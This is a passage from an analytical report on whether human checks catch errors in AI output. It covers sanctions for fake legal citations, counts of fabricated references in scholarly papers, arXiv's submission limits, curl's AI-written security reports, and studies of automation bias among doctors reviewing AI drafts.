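| 2 | Legal practice | Sanctions make skipping the check too expensive |
| 3 | Academic publishing | Reviewers can't keep up with the volume |
| 4 | Content platforms | Platforms reward attention, however the work was produced |

Cao describes a second stage in which lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing because the consequences of not checking are worse than the effort of checking. Cao's evidence is the *Mata* opinion and Baylson's 2023 order. These show that courts punish fake citations and demand certificates, but neither shows how many lawyers check.

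Cao's inequality also leaves out the chance of detection. Checking helps a judge directly, because a judge who finds a fake citation can't rely on it, but a lawyer who skips the check is sanctioned only if someone else finds the error. The inequality is also about how the work was produced, while judges mainly want to know whether the cited law is real.

Liu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe the problem as "not yet self-correcting" and call sanctions reactive and uneven. Their evidence is the growing number of filings with fabricated citations, together with court opinions such as a 2025 Indiana opinion that found lesser sanctions "insufficient to deter the conduct". Lawyers in several of the cases they cite blamed a lack of time.

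Cao's claim can't be literally true, because cases keep appearing in which lawyers plainly didn't check. It is still unclear whether most lawyers do check and, if so, whether sanctions are the reason. A growing number of cases is weak evidence that sanctions have no effect, because the number depends on much more than how carefully lawyers check.

### What the counts can show

An entry in Charlotin's database may record only a warning or an unfinished inquiry, so the database is not a list of sanctions. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

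Vaquill sells legal data, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but it took its yearly figures from the database's downloadable file. The figures also agree closely with an earlier count from the same database. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives 208 lawyer cases for 2025, one more than Vaquill.

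| Year | All American entries (Langham, to 27 July 2026) | American entries involving lawyers (Vaquill, to 10 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465 lawyer cases, a little over twice the 2025 figure. That would be much slower growth than the nearly fifteenfold rise from 2024 to 2025.

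Publicity after *Mata* didn't stop the errors. The programmer Willison (2025) recalled that in 2023 he had predicted the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and called that prediction naive.

The number of known court cases involving AI-hallucinated citations could rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and check 80% of them, leaving 2,000 unchecked. The next year they file 100,000 and check 95%, leaving 5,000 unchecked. If courts catch the same share of errors in both years, there will be two and a half times as many cases in the second, although a lawyer is only a quarter as likely to skip the check. The number would also rise if courts caught a larger share of errors. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes the 719 cases known at that point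 as a tiny fraction of American litigation.

Penalties may also have become less common per case. Langham describes a crackdown, but by her figures courts imposed money sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 59 to 21. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a decision on penalties, so the true fall is likely smaller, but the figures don't show that courts are punishing a larger share of offenders.

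The lawyers who get caught mostly work in small practices, and half of the 129 firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices. Small firms also make up much of the American profession, so they do not necessarily make more errors per brief. Pfefferkorn suggests that these lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support, which makes an AI draft tempting and leaves less time to check it. In the formula, the burden of checking is greater for a lawyer with no spare hours and nobody to delegate to.

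Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and judges called out one family-court lawyer four times within 30 days. That lawyer may have filed all four documents before the first judge complained, so the repetition may not show that deterrence failed.

To measure deterrence, researchers would need to randomly sample filings each year and look up every citation. If the share of AI-assisted briefs with a fake citation fell after courts raised penalties, and fell less in courts that had not raised them, the sanctions probably caused some of the drop. Researchers would also have to account for changes in the models, which could lower the error rate even if lawyers checked no more than before.

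### People whom sanctions barely reach

Self-represented litigants must comply with Rule 11, as lawyers must, but courts seldom punish them heavily. In 25 American cases from January 2026 in Charlotin's list, 16 such litigants received a warning, three had no recorded sanction and one paid $500. Judges have good reason to be lenient, since many of these litigants don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they have no law licence to lose.

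A larger fine won't deter a litigant who doesn't know that AI citations can be wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts explain the risks of AI in their existing guides for people without lawyers, and that governments make case law easier to search for free. They point to Canada, where one tribunal expected a litigant to check AI citations with "a simple search on CanLII", a free national database. American courts can't assume that litigants are able to check citations so easily. Liu and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties might drive self-represented litigants away from AI, while opposing lawyers keep using it with proper checking tools.

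The companies that make the tools do not sign court filings, so Rule 11 does not apply to them either. Madeleine Clare Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator could barely control. The term compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the operators had to respond to confusing information from automated systems.

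Most of the sanctioned lawyers don't fit this description well. They could not control what the model wrote, but they could have looked up the cases before signing, and nobody forced them to file. The term fits better when the signer has little real chance to check, as with the Delaware lawyer who received a brief at the last minute, or a self-represented litigant who can't afford a legal database.

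Companies make it harder for users to judge the risk when they advertise a tool as more reliable than it is. Pfefferkorn argues that their marketing should not "outgun their disclaimers". Courts could consider such claims when they decide whether a lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, as the judge in *Gharavi* considered reliance on Bloomberg Law. But if courts excuse everyone who trusted a well-known product, lawyers will have less reason to read the cases they cite.

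## Reviewers before publication, and rising volume

Courts sanction a lawyer after a false filing has reached a judge. A gatekeeper is a person or body, such as a journal editor or the moderator of an online archive, that can stop work before others rely on it. Gatekeepers can refuse faulty work only if somebody notices the fault in time.

### What reviewers look for

In peer review, an editor usually asks two or three unpaid experts whether the work is new, whether the methods suit the question and whether the results support the conclusions. Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript alone and seldom rerun an analysis, so peer review verifies less than people often assume. Journals also seldom ask reviewers to look up the references. A reviewer may scan the list for important omissions, but can easily miss an invented reference with a plausible title.

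Moderators at preprint servers, where authors post papers online before peer review, check less than peer reviewers do. On arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs in its category, meets basic scholarly standards and would interest researchers. arXiv says that moderation isn't peer review. A paper's presence there shows only that a specialist saw no reason to reject it.

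### Errors planted in manuscripts

Long before chatbots, several medical journals tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious drug trial with 10 major errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of all reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

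The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*. The 221 who replied mentioned two on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers on papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (29%) in the first paper, and training them barely helped.

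An editor normally has more than one report. If each of three reviewers independently had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, together they would catch 64% of errors (1 − 0.71³). But errors differ in difficulty. If each reviewer had a 58% chance of spotting any error in the easier half and no chance of spotting the rest, the average would still be 29%, but three reviewers would catch only 46%.

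These old results are a rough baseline for human reviewers. They come from medicine and mostly concern errors of method, which take more skill to recognise than a fake reference. A reviewer can easily confirm that a reference is fake, but must first think to look it up.

### Fake references in 2.5 million papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured how many fake references get into the scientific literature. The researchers extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in an index built from the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This search matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that probably weren't academic works, such as news articles, and the researchers searched again with cleaner titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

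Some real references still matched nothing, so the researchers counted only the increase in the unmatched rate since before language models. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references matched nothing in 2021 and 14 did in 2025, they would count four in every 1,000 as invented.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

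| Source | Papers examined | References examined | Estimated fake share | Estimated fakes that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

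If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fake references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, which holds articles that had already passed peer review. It has the most fakes because it is so large. (The researchers examined a tenth of its recent papers, and the monthly figure appears to be scaled up to the whole collection.)

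The estimate is probably low. It counts only invented titles, so it misses real titles with invented authors, and the Google Scholar step accepts a missing work if several papers cite it. An unrelated change in citation habits, such as citing more reports that databases don't index, would raise the estimate. But fake references were more common in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields, and that pattern is hard to explain by such a change.

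Most of the affected papers contain only a few fake references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Moderators therefore can't solve the problem by rejecting papers that look entirely fake. The affected papers also tend to come from people with little experience of the literature. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than those of similar papers without unmatched references.

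### How many fakes moderators and journals stop

The same researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fake, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of fake references passed moderation.

These figures are consistent if rejected manuscripts contain about 5.6% of all submitted references. Of every 100,000 references, 5,600 would be in rejected manuscripts, with about 123 fakes, and 94,400 in accepted ones, with about 461. Moderators would then stop 123 of 584 fakes, or 21%. Rejecting the same number of manuscripts at random would stop about 6%, so moderation does much better than chance, although nobody designed it to check references. The 21% can include fakes that moderators didn't notice, because rejecting a paper for being thin also stops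 its fake references. Its authors can still post it elsewhere.

To test whether journals catch fake references, the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They found that 85.3% of the fake references remained in the published versions. Authors probably removed some of the other 14.7% without a reviewer's prompting, because they found the mistake themselves or cut the passage for another reason.

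However, the 85.3% covers only papers that journals published, so it leaves out fakes that journals stopped by rejecting the paper. Suppose 1,000 fake references are spread evenly over preprints, and journals reject 40% of those preprints for good. At the 85.3% rate, 512 of the 600 fakes in the remaining papers would survive, or 51% of the original 1,000. Rejection probably has a smaller effect than in this example, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal.

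A journal's prestige is a poor guide to whether its references are real. In PubMed Central, the most influential tenth of journals had clearly fewer fake references, and the least influential tenth had clearly more. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Conference papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers have a few weeks to judge thousands of submissions. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all 17,842 papers from six large conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025), including workshop papers. They compared cited titles with database records using this formula:

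similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other) ÷ (length of the longer title)

Titles counted as a match if they scored at least 0.9, the score for two 60-character titles that differ by six edits. That left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The researchers looked these up by hand and confirmed at least one fake reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of the papers had at least one. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only references that mention arXiv or one of these conferences.

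About two-thirds of the 295 papers had just one or two suspicious references. Sakai and colleagues think that only a reviewer who knows the cited topic very well would notice one fake in a list of about 40. As submissions grew, conferences lowered the qualifications for reviewers, which made noticing a fake less likely. Some conferences also threaten to reject a late reviewer's own papers, which encourages reviewers to work quickly without giving them any reason to open a reference.

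Cao reports that at least 50 of 300 submissions to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The finding comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. This rate of one in six isn't comparable to the much lower EMNLP rate, because the ICLR papers were submissions, many of which the conference would reject. The 300 papers also represent the whole conference only if GPTZero picked them at random.

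The rate is lower but also rising in computing education, a slower-moving field. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted a reference as fake only if repeated searches failed to find it and it contained provably false details. They found three fake references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

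### Fixed hours and more papers

If the number of reviewing hours stays the same, the time for each paper falls as papers increase:

time per paper = total reviewing hours ÷ number of papers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Suppose its moderators give 5,000 hours a month between them (an invented figure). They would have had 30 minutes per submission in 2016, 15 in 2024 and a little over seven in 2026.

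Seven minutes isn't enough to check a reference list. The arXiv papers in the audit had about 30 references each, so at two minutes per lookup, checking one paper would take about an hour. Checking every submission from September 2026 would take about 40,000 hours, or a month's work for about 250 full-time staff.

The average also doesn't show which papers take up the time. CERN Courier (2026) reports that rejections at arXiv have risen, and that the number of submissions held for closer review has risen even faster. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, so good papers can wait days or weeks.

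A bad paper now takes far less time to write than to assess. The technology writer 闻乐 (2026) describes how the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write up a nonexistent experiment in 54 seconds. The effect is visible in journals too. Cao cites a count of papers that use NHANES, a large American health survey, to link a single factor to a disease. After years at a steady rate, their number rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available.

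Reviewing hours aren't entirely fixed, since a conference can require everyone who submits a paper to review other submissions. This works when more papers come from more people, but not when each person writes more papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an author who writes one paper owes three reviews, while an author who writes four with AI owes 12 and presumably doesn't want to spend a week on them.

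Volume is only part of the problem. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most planted errors in 1998, before AI papers added to the volume, and reviewers didn't look up references then either. Halving submissions would shorten arXiv's queue, but it would do little to catch fake references unless somebody used the extra time to check them.

### arXiv's limits on submissions

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. The Decoder notes that these papers were never officially among the accepted types, although moderators had allowed them at their discretion. In January 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. Penalties for unchecked AI output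 followed in May, and since 1 October nobody may submit more than two papers a month. According to 闻乐, arXiv also kept a limit from 2024 of three submissions under consideration at once.

The surveys rule saves moderators work by passing it to journals, whose reviewers are also short of time. Someone who writes an honest survey may now wait months for a journal's decision before posting it. The endorsement rule is no obstacle for someone in a well-connected department, but it could shut out a careful researcher who doesn't know anybody on arXiv.

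A paper counts towards the monthly limit of the person who submits it, but not towards its co-authors' limits. Rejected papers count too, because moderators have already spent time on them. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably produce.

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't prove that arXiv's limit on submissions per author failed, because submissions might have risen faster without it. Most researchers never submit two papers in a month, so the limit doesn't affect them, and about 21,100 people submitting two each could produce the whole October total. A better test would be whether moderators now spend less time on each month's worst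 papers, or whether good papers appear sooner.

Avasthi (2026) argues that the limit punishes the wrong people. A student posting thesis chapters has to spread them over several months, and so does a laboratory that finishes three papers together after two years of work. A paper mill (a business that sells fake or worthless papers) can rotate its submitters. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns too. The limit therefore affects honest researchers unevenly. A group of ten will barely notice it, while someone who works alone and has six papers ready will post the last two in the third month.

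Counting rejected papers toward the monthly limit gives authors a reason to check a paper before sending it, since a rejected one uses up half of that limit. Avasthi objects that it also discourages people from sharing unusual work that a moderator might turn down. That seems a real loss, but arXiv could reduce it by counting only rejections for careless or fabricated content, and not those of honest papers a moderator thought too narrow.

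Avasthi would rather sort papers by the evidence attached to them. Papers that include their data, code and records of AI use would move quickly, and the rest would wait for closer inspection. Honest experimenters already have most of these files. The scheme suits laboratory science much better than pure mathematics or philosophy, where there may be no data to attach. Moderators would also need software to check that the files support the paper.

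### Suspension for fake references

An author who submits unchecked AI output to arXiv now risks a year's suspension. According to CERN Courier, arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before suspending anyone, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in real numbers. It uses software to find suspicious papers, and readers can report any that get through. Afterward, arXiv may require the suspended author's next few submissions, typically three, to have passed peer review elsewhere.

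arXiv's suspensions work more like legal sanctions than like moderation, because authors who expect to be caught have a reason to check their work. Like legal sanctions, they depend on detection. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv's staff can enforce the rule at such a scale. The estimate that 78.8% of fakes pass moderation predates the suspensions, so arXiv may catch more of them now.

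An author who opens every reference faces little risk from the rule itself. Co-authors face more, because arXiv normally holds all of them responsible. A statistician who contributed one analysis could lose access for a year because a colleague pasted in a fake reference. arXiv makes an exception for people whose names were added without their permission. It also lets collaborations of thousands identify and punish the member at fault, but it doesn't extend this to a five-person team, whose members may have divided the work just as strictly.

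Sakai and colleagues advise against punishing authors automatically, because a fake reference doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the paper. The author may have copied it from Google Scholar or reference-management software. arXiv's standard of evidence should protect some of these authors, but a single fake reference would look much the same whether an AI system invented it or the author copied it. Copying a reference without opening it is careless, but a year's suspension seems harsh for one copied entry, and a required correction would fix the paper sooner.

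Screening software can also flag honest papers by mistake. If that happened to one in every 1,000 of September's submissions, about 40 papers would depend on tired volunteers to clear them.

### Screening reference lists by machine

Software can look up references much faster than reviewers can. Many journals already match reference lists to Crossref's records during production, mainly so that readers can click through to the sources. A reference that matches nothing usually appears without a link. Journals could use these failed matches to catch many fakes before publication, but nobody has to act on them.

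Badalova and Mayr report that checks on the final versions of accepted papers for the 2026 ACL conference found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 of them. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers. Running the same check on the day of submission would have spared reviewers from reading these papers.

False alarms are the main problem for honest authors. Badalova and Mayr found that the five lookup programs they tested wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 faulty references. Denny and colleagues started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fakes. They also examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was right and the publisher's data was wrong.

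A conference can reduce false alarms by acting only on papers with several suspicious references. The data from Sakai and colleagues show how many fakes this rule would miss.

| Suspicious references needed to flag a paper | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed fake | Papers flagged wrongly | Share of the 295 affected papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 2,655 | 100% |
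| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 522 | 58% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 72 | 33% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 18 | 20% |

The first row reaches 100% only because the researchers found all 295 papers this way. An automatic penalty would need a criterion like the one in the last row, and even that would have wrongly penalized 18 papers.

If a flag leads only to a question, the first row is workable. The submission system could show authors any reference it can't find and ask for a link or a copy of the first page. At two minutes each, answering for all 4,104 suspicious references in the 17,842 papers would take authors about 137 hours. Looking up all 741,656 references by hand at the same pace would take almost 25,000 hours. Sakai and colleagues also favour giving authors tools to check their references before they submit.

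A historian who cites archives, or a researcher who cites journals in languages the databases cover badly, would get many more questions than a computer scientist. Authors could answer with a forged page, as the lawyers in *Mata* in effect did, so an editor would need to open a few of the answers. The system would check only that a source exists, so reviewers would still have to notice when a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

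### curl's security reports

Software maintainers face a similar flood, but a bad security report is harder to dismiss than a bad reference. curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team of volunteers read reports of possible security flaws. For years the project paid a reward for each genuine flaw reported.

By 2025, about 20% of the reports curl received were written by AI, and only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw, according to Cao. The team couldn't ignore the rest, because missing a real flaw might expose a huge number of users. If an average report takes two hours to investigate, the team spends 40 hours for each real flaw it finds.

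AI-written reports don't account for most of that waste. Even if all of them were worthless and curl had removed every one, the share of valid reports would have risen only from 5% to just over 6%. Either people sent many worthless reports without AI, or the team recognised only some of the AI-written ones.

In 2025 the curl project began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. The question takes a few seconds to answer, but it relies on people telling the truth. A ban on AI would have kept out useful work. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, and the maintainers fixed dozens of bugs as a result.

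Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of January 2026, which removed the reason to send 50 guesses in the hope that one would pay. Unlike arXiv's limit, the change didn't restrict how many reports anyone could send. But an honest researcher who spends a week confirming a real flaw in curl no longer gets paid for it either.

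## Whether human reviewers notice AI errors

A reviewer who has time to read a piece of work may still miss its errors. Medicine has the best evidence on how often this happens with AI output, because hospitals had second checks long before AI and researchers have tested doctors on material with known errors. Cao calls checking in clinical medicine intact, but bases this on doctors still reviewing AI output, not on how many errors they catch.

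### Second checks in medicine

Many European breast-screening programmes use double reading. Two radiologists examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third radiologist or a group discussion settles any disagreement. If each reader independently spots 80% of cancers, between them they will spot 96%.

Pharmacists check prescriptions before dispensing them and can often see what else a patient takes, so they can notice a dangerous combination that the prescriber overlooked. In two Boston hospitals, Lucian Leape and colleagues (1995) found that staff intercepted about half of the errors doctors made when ordering drugs, but only 2% of the errors made when giving the drugs to patients.

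Sign-off is a much weaker check than either. A doctor reads and signs a document that somebody else drafted, often without a separate record to compare it with.

Breast screening also has an unusual way to estimate roughly how many cancers its readers miss, which is to count those that appear between screening rounds. Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved about 106,000 women, used this method to test a new arrangement in which software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, two read the high-risk ones, and all of them could see the software's marks. In the trial's final results in 2026, this arrangement found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that radiologists can work well with AI, but it doesn't show how often they noticed the software's errors, because the share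 of cancers found reflects both the software's help and the readers' vigilance.

### Automation bias, overload and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It appeared in medicine well before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Doctors accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

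Reviewers can miss AI errors for reasons other than automation bias. An overloaded doctor who skims a draft would miss the same mistake if a colleague had written it. To tell whether automation bias is the cause, researchers need to compare how people judge similar cases with and without the AI's answer.

Trusting the AI can also be reasonable. If it is right in 95% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 85%, a doctor who always accepts its answer will do better than one who ignores it, but will catch none of its errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a paper about legal AI, therefore defines appropriate reliance by two rates, how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

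Together these rates determine whether review helps at all. If every mistake matters equally, a reviewer improves on accepting everything only when:

catch rate × error rate > share of correct answers spoiled × (1 − error rate)

If 50 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong and a reviewer fixes a third of them, or about 17, review lowers accuracy when the reviewer also spoils more than 17 of the 950 correct answers (1.8%). If only 10 answers are wrong, the same reviewer fixes about three, so spoiling more than three of the 990 correct answers lowers accuracy. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article that raises the possibility that doctors' supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. But some mistakes matter more than others. A doctor who orders a few needless tests but catches one stroke the AI missed has probably done more good than harm.

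### Doctors editing AI drafts

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor edits and sends. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this process with 20 primary care doctors from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor saw 18 simulated messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctor's edits removed each error.

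The 20 doctors missed, on average, 66.6% of the four faulty AI drafts, which would have given patients wrong advice. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought they were safe to use. The experiment had no comparison with drafts written by people, so it can't show whether the doctors missed the errors because of automation bias or ordinary haste.

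AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, rely on the same kind of review. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, producing 565 notes. After two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, with a third breaking ties, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that were impossible because the consultations were by telephone. In one of these consultations, the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash.

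A doctor who had just finished that call should easily recognise such an error if they read that part of the note, but hospitals seldom know whether doctors read it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, across 960 AI-written notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. An unchanged note may have been correct or unread, and a heavily edited one may have needed only changes of style, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of the catch rate.

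Error counts can mislead too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have counted things that a clinician would reasonably ignore, so the clinicians did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the faulty notes. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires an experiment with an agreed list of errors.

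Human review has worked well for older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which a reader notices even without remembering the conversation. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, so they may be harder to notice.

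### Missing information

Two of the reviews of medical AI tools treat omissions as especially hard to notice because they leave no text to check. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that doctors may need access to the source notes to verify an AI summary of a patient's chart, and that the summary can't replace reading the chart.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on human reviewers, but they do not give a clear picture. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, although four faulty drafts are too few to compare the two rates reliably. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in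 reports found 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to spot than missing facts because the sentence often stops making sense.

AI checkers have a much clearer weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked AI checkers to score each note. When the error was an addition or alteration, eight versions of the checker gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%. A hospital that adds such a checker to support its doctors would get little help with missing facts.

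AI checkers detected more omissions when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. It still failed when a fact left out of one section was mentioned in another, such as a finding missing from the examination section but referred to in the conclusion. The same approach might help doctors, since it replaces an open question ("is anything missing?") with a series of lookups. But the study tested only AI checkers, and a doctor would need time to check nearly 40 facts per consultation.

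### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In an experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

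*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* later tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The table covers the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, and shows how often readers called them unremarkable with and without the AI.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans called unremarkable: no AI | Scans called unremarkable: false AI finding |
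|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The aneurysm study is small, with 30 ratings behind each percentage, but it shows how readers did without help. The mammogram study compares only right and wrong suggestions, so part of its large drop may come from losing good advice and the rest from following bad advice. Its 30% error rate is also probably much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product.

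Wrong suggestions are a particular problem for double reading. If two inexperienced readers see the same wrong suggestion, and each has an independent 19.8% chance of rating the mammogram correctly, there is a 36% chance that at least one gets it right. For two very experienced readers, the chance is 70%. The real figures would probably be lower, because a suggestion that persuades one reader is likely to persuade the other.

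Later work has mostly found smaller effects than the mammogram experiment did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. The AI's feedback still helped both groups overall, even though the model performed poorly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

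Reviewers can also recognise an error but still act on the AI's answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and recommended what to do next while seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed their recommendation to fit the AI's estimate. A hospital that audited only the ratings would miss these mistakes.

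Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

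Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, faulty advice lowered the share of cases with the right main diagnosis by 18.3 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had errors. If the harm was confined to those three, the share with the right main diagnosis fell by about 37 points in them.

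The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. But the errors still had a large effect on doctors after 20 hours of training, which included practice in judging AI output critically. The model was GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends less on the model than on how doctors respond to plausible advice.

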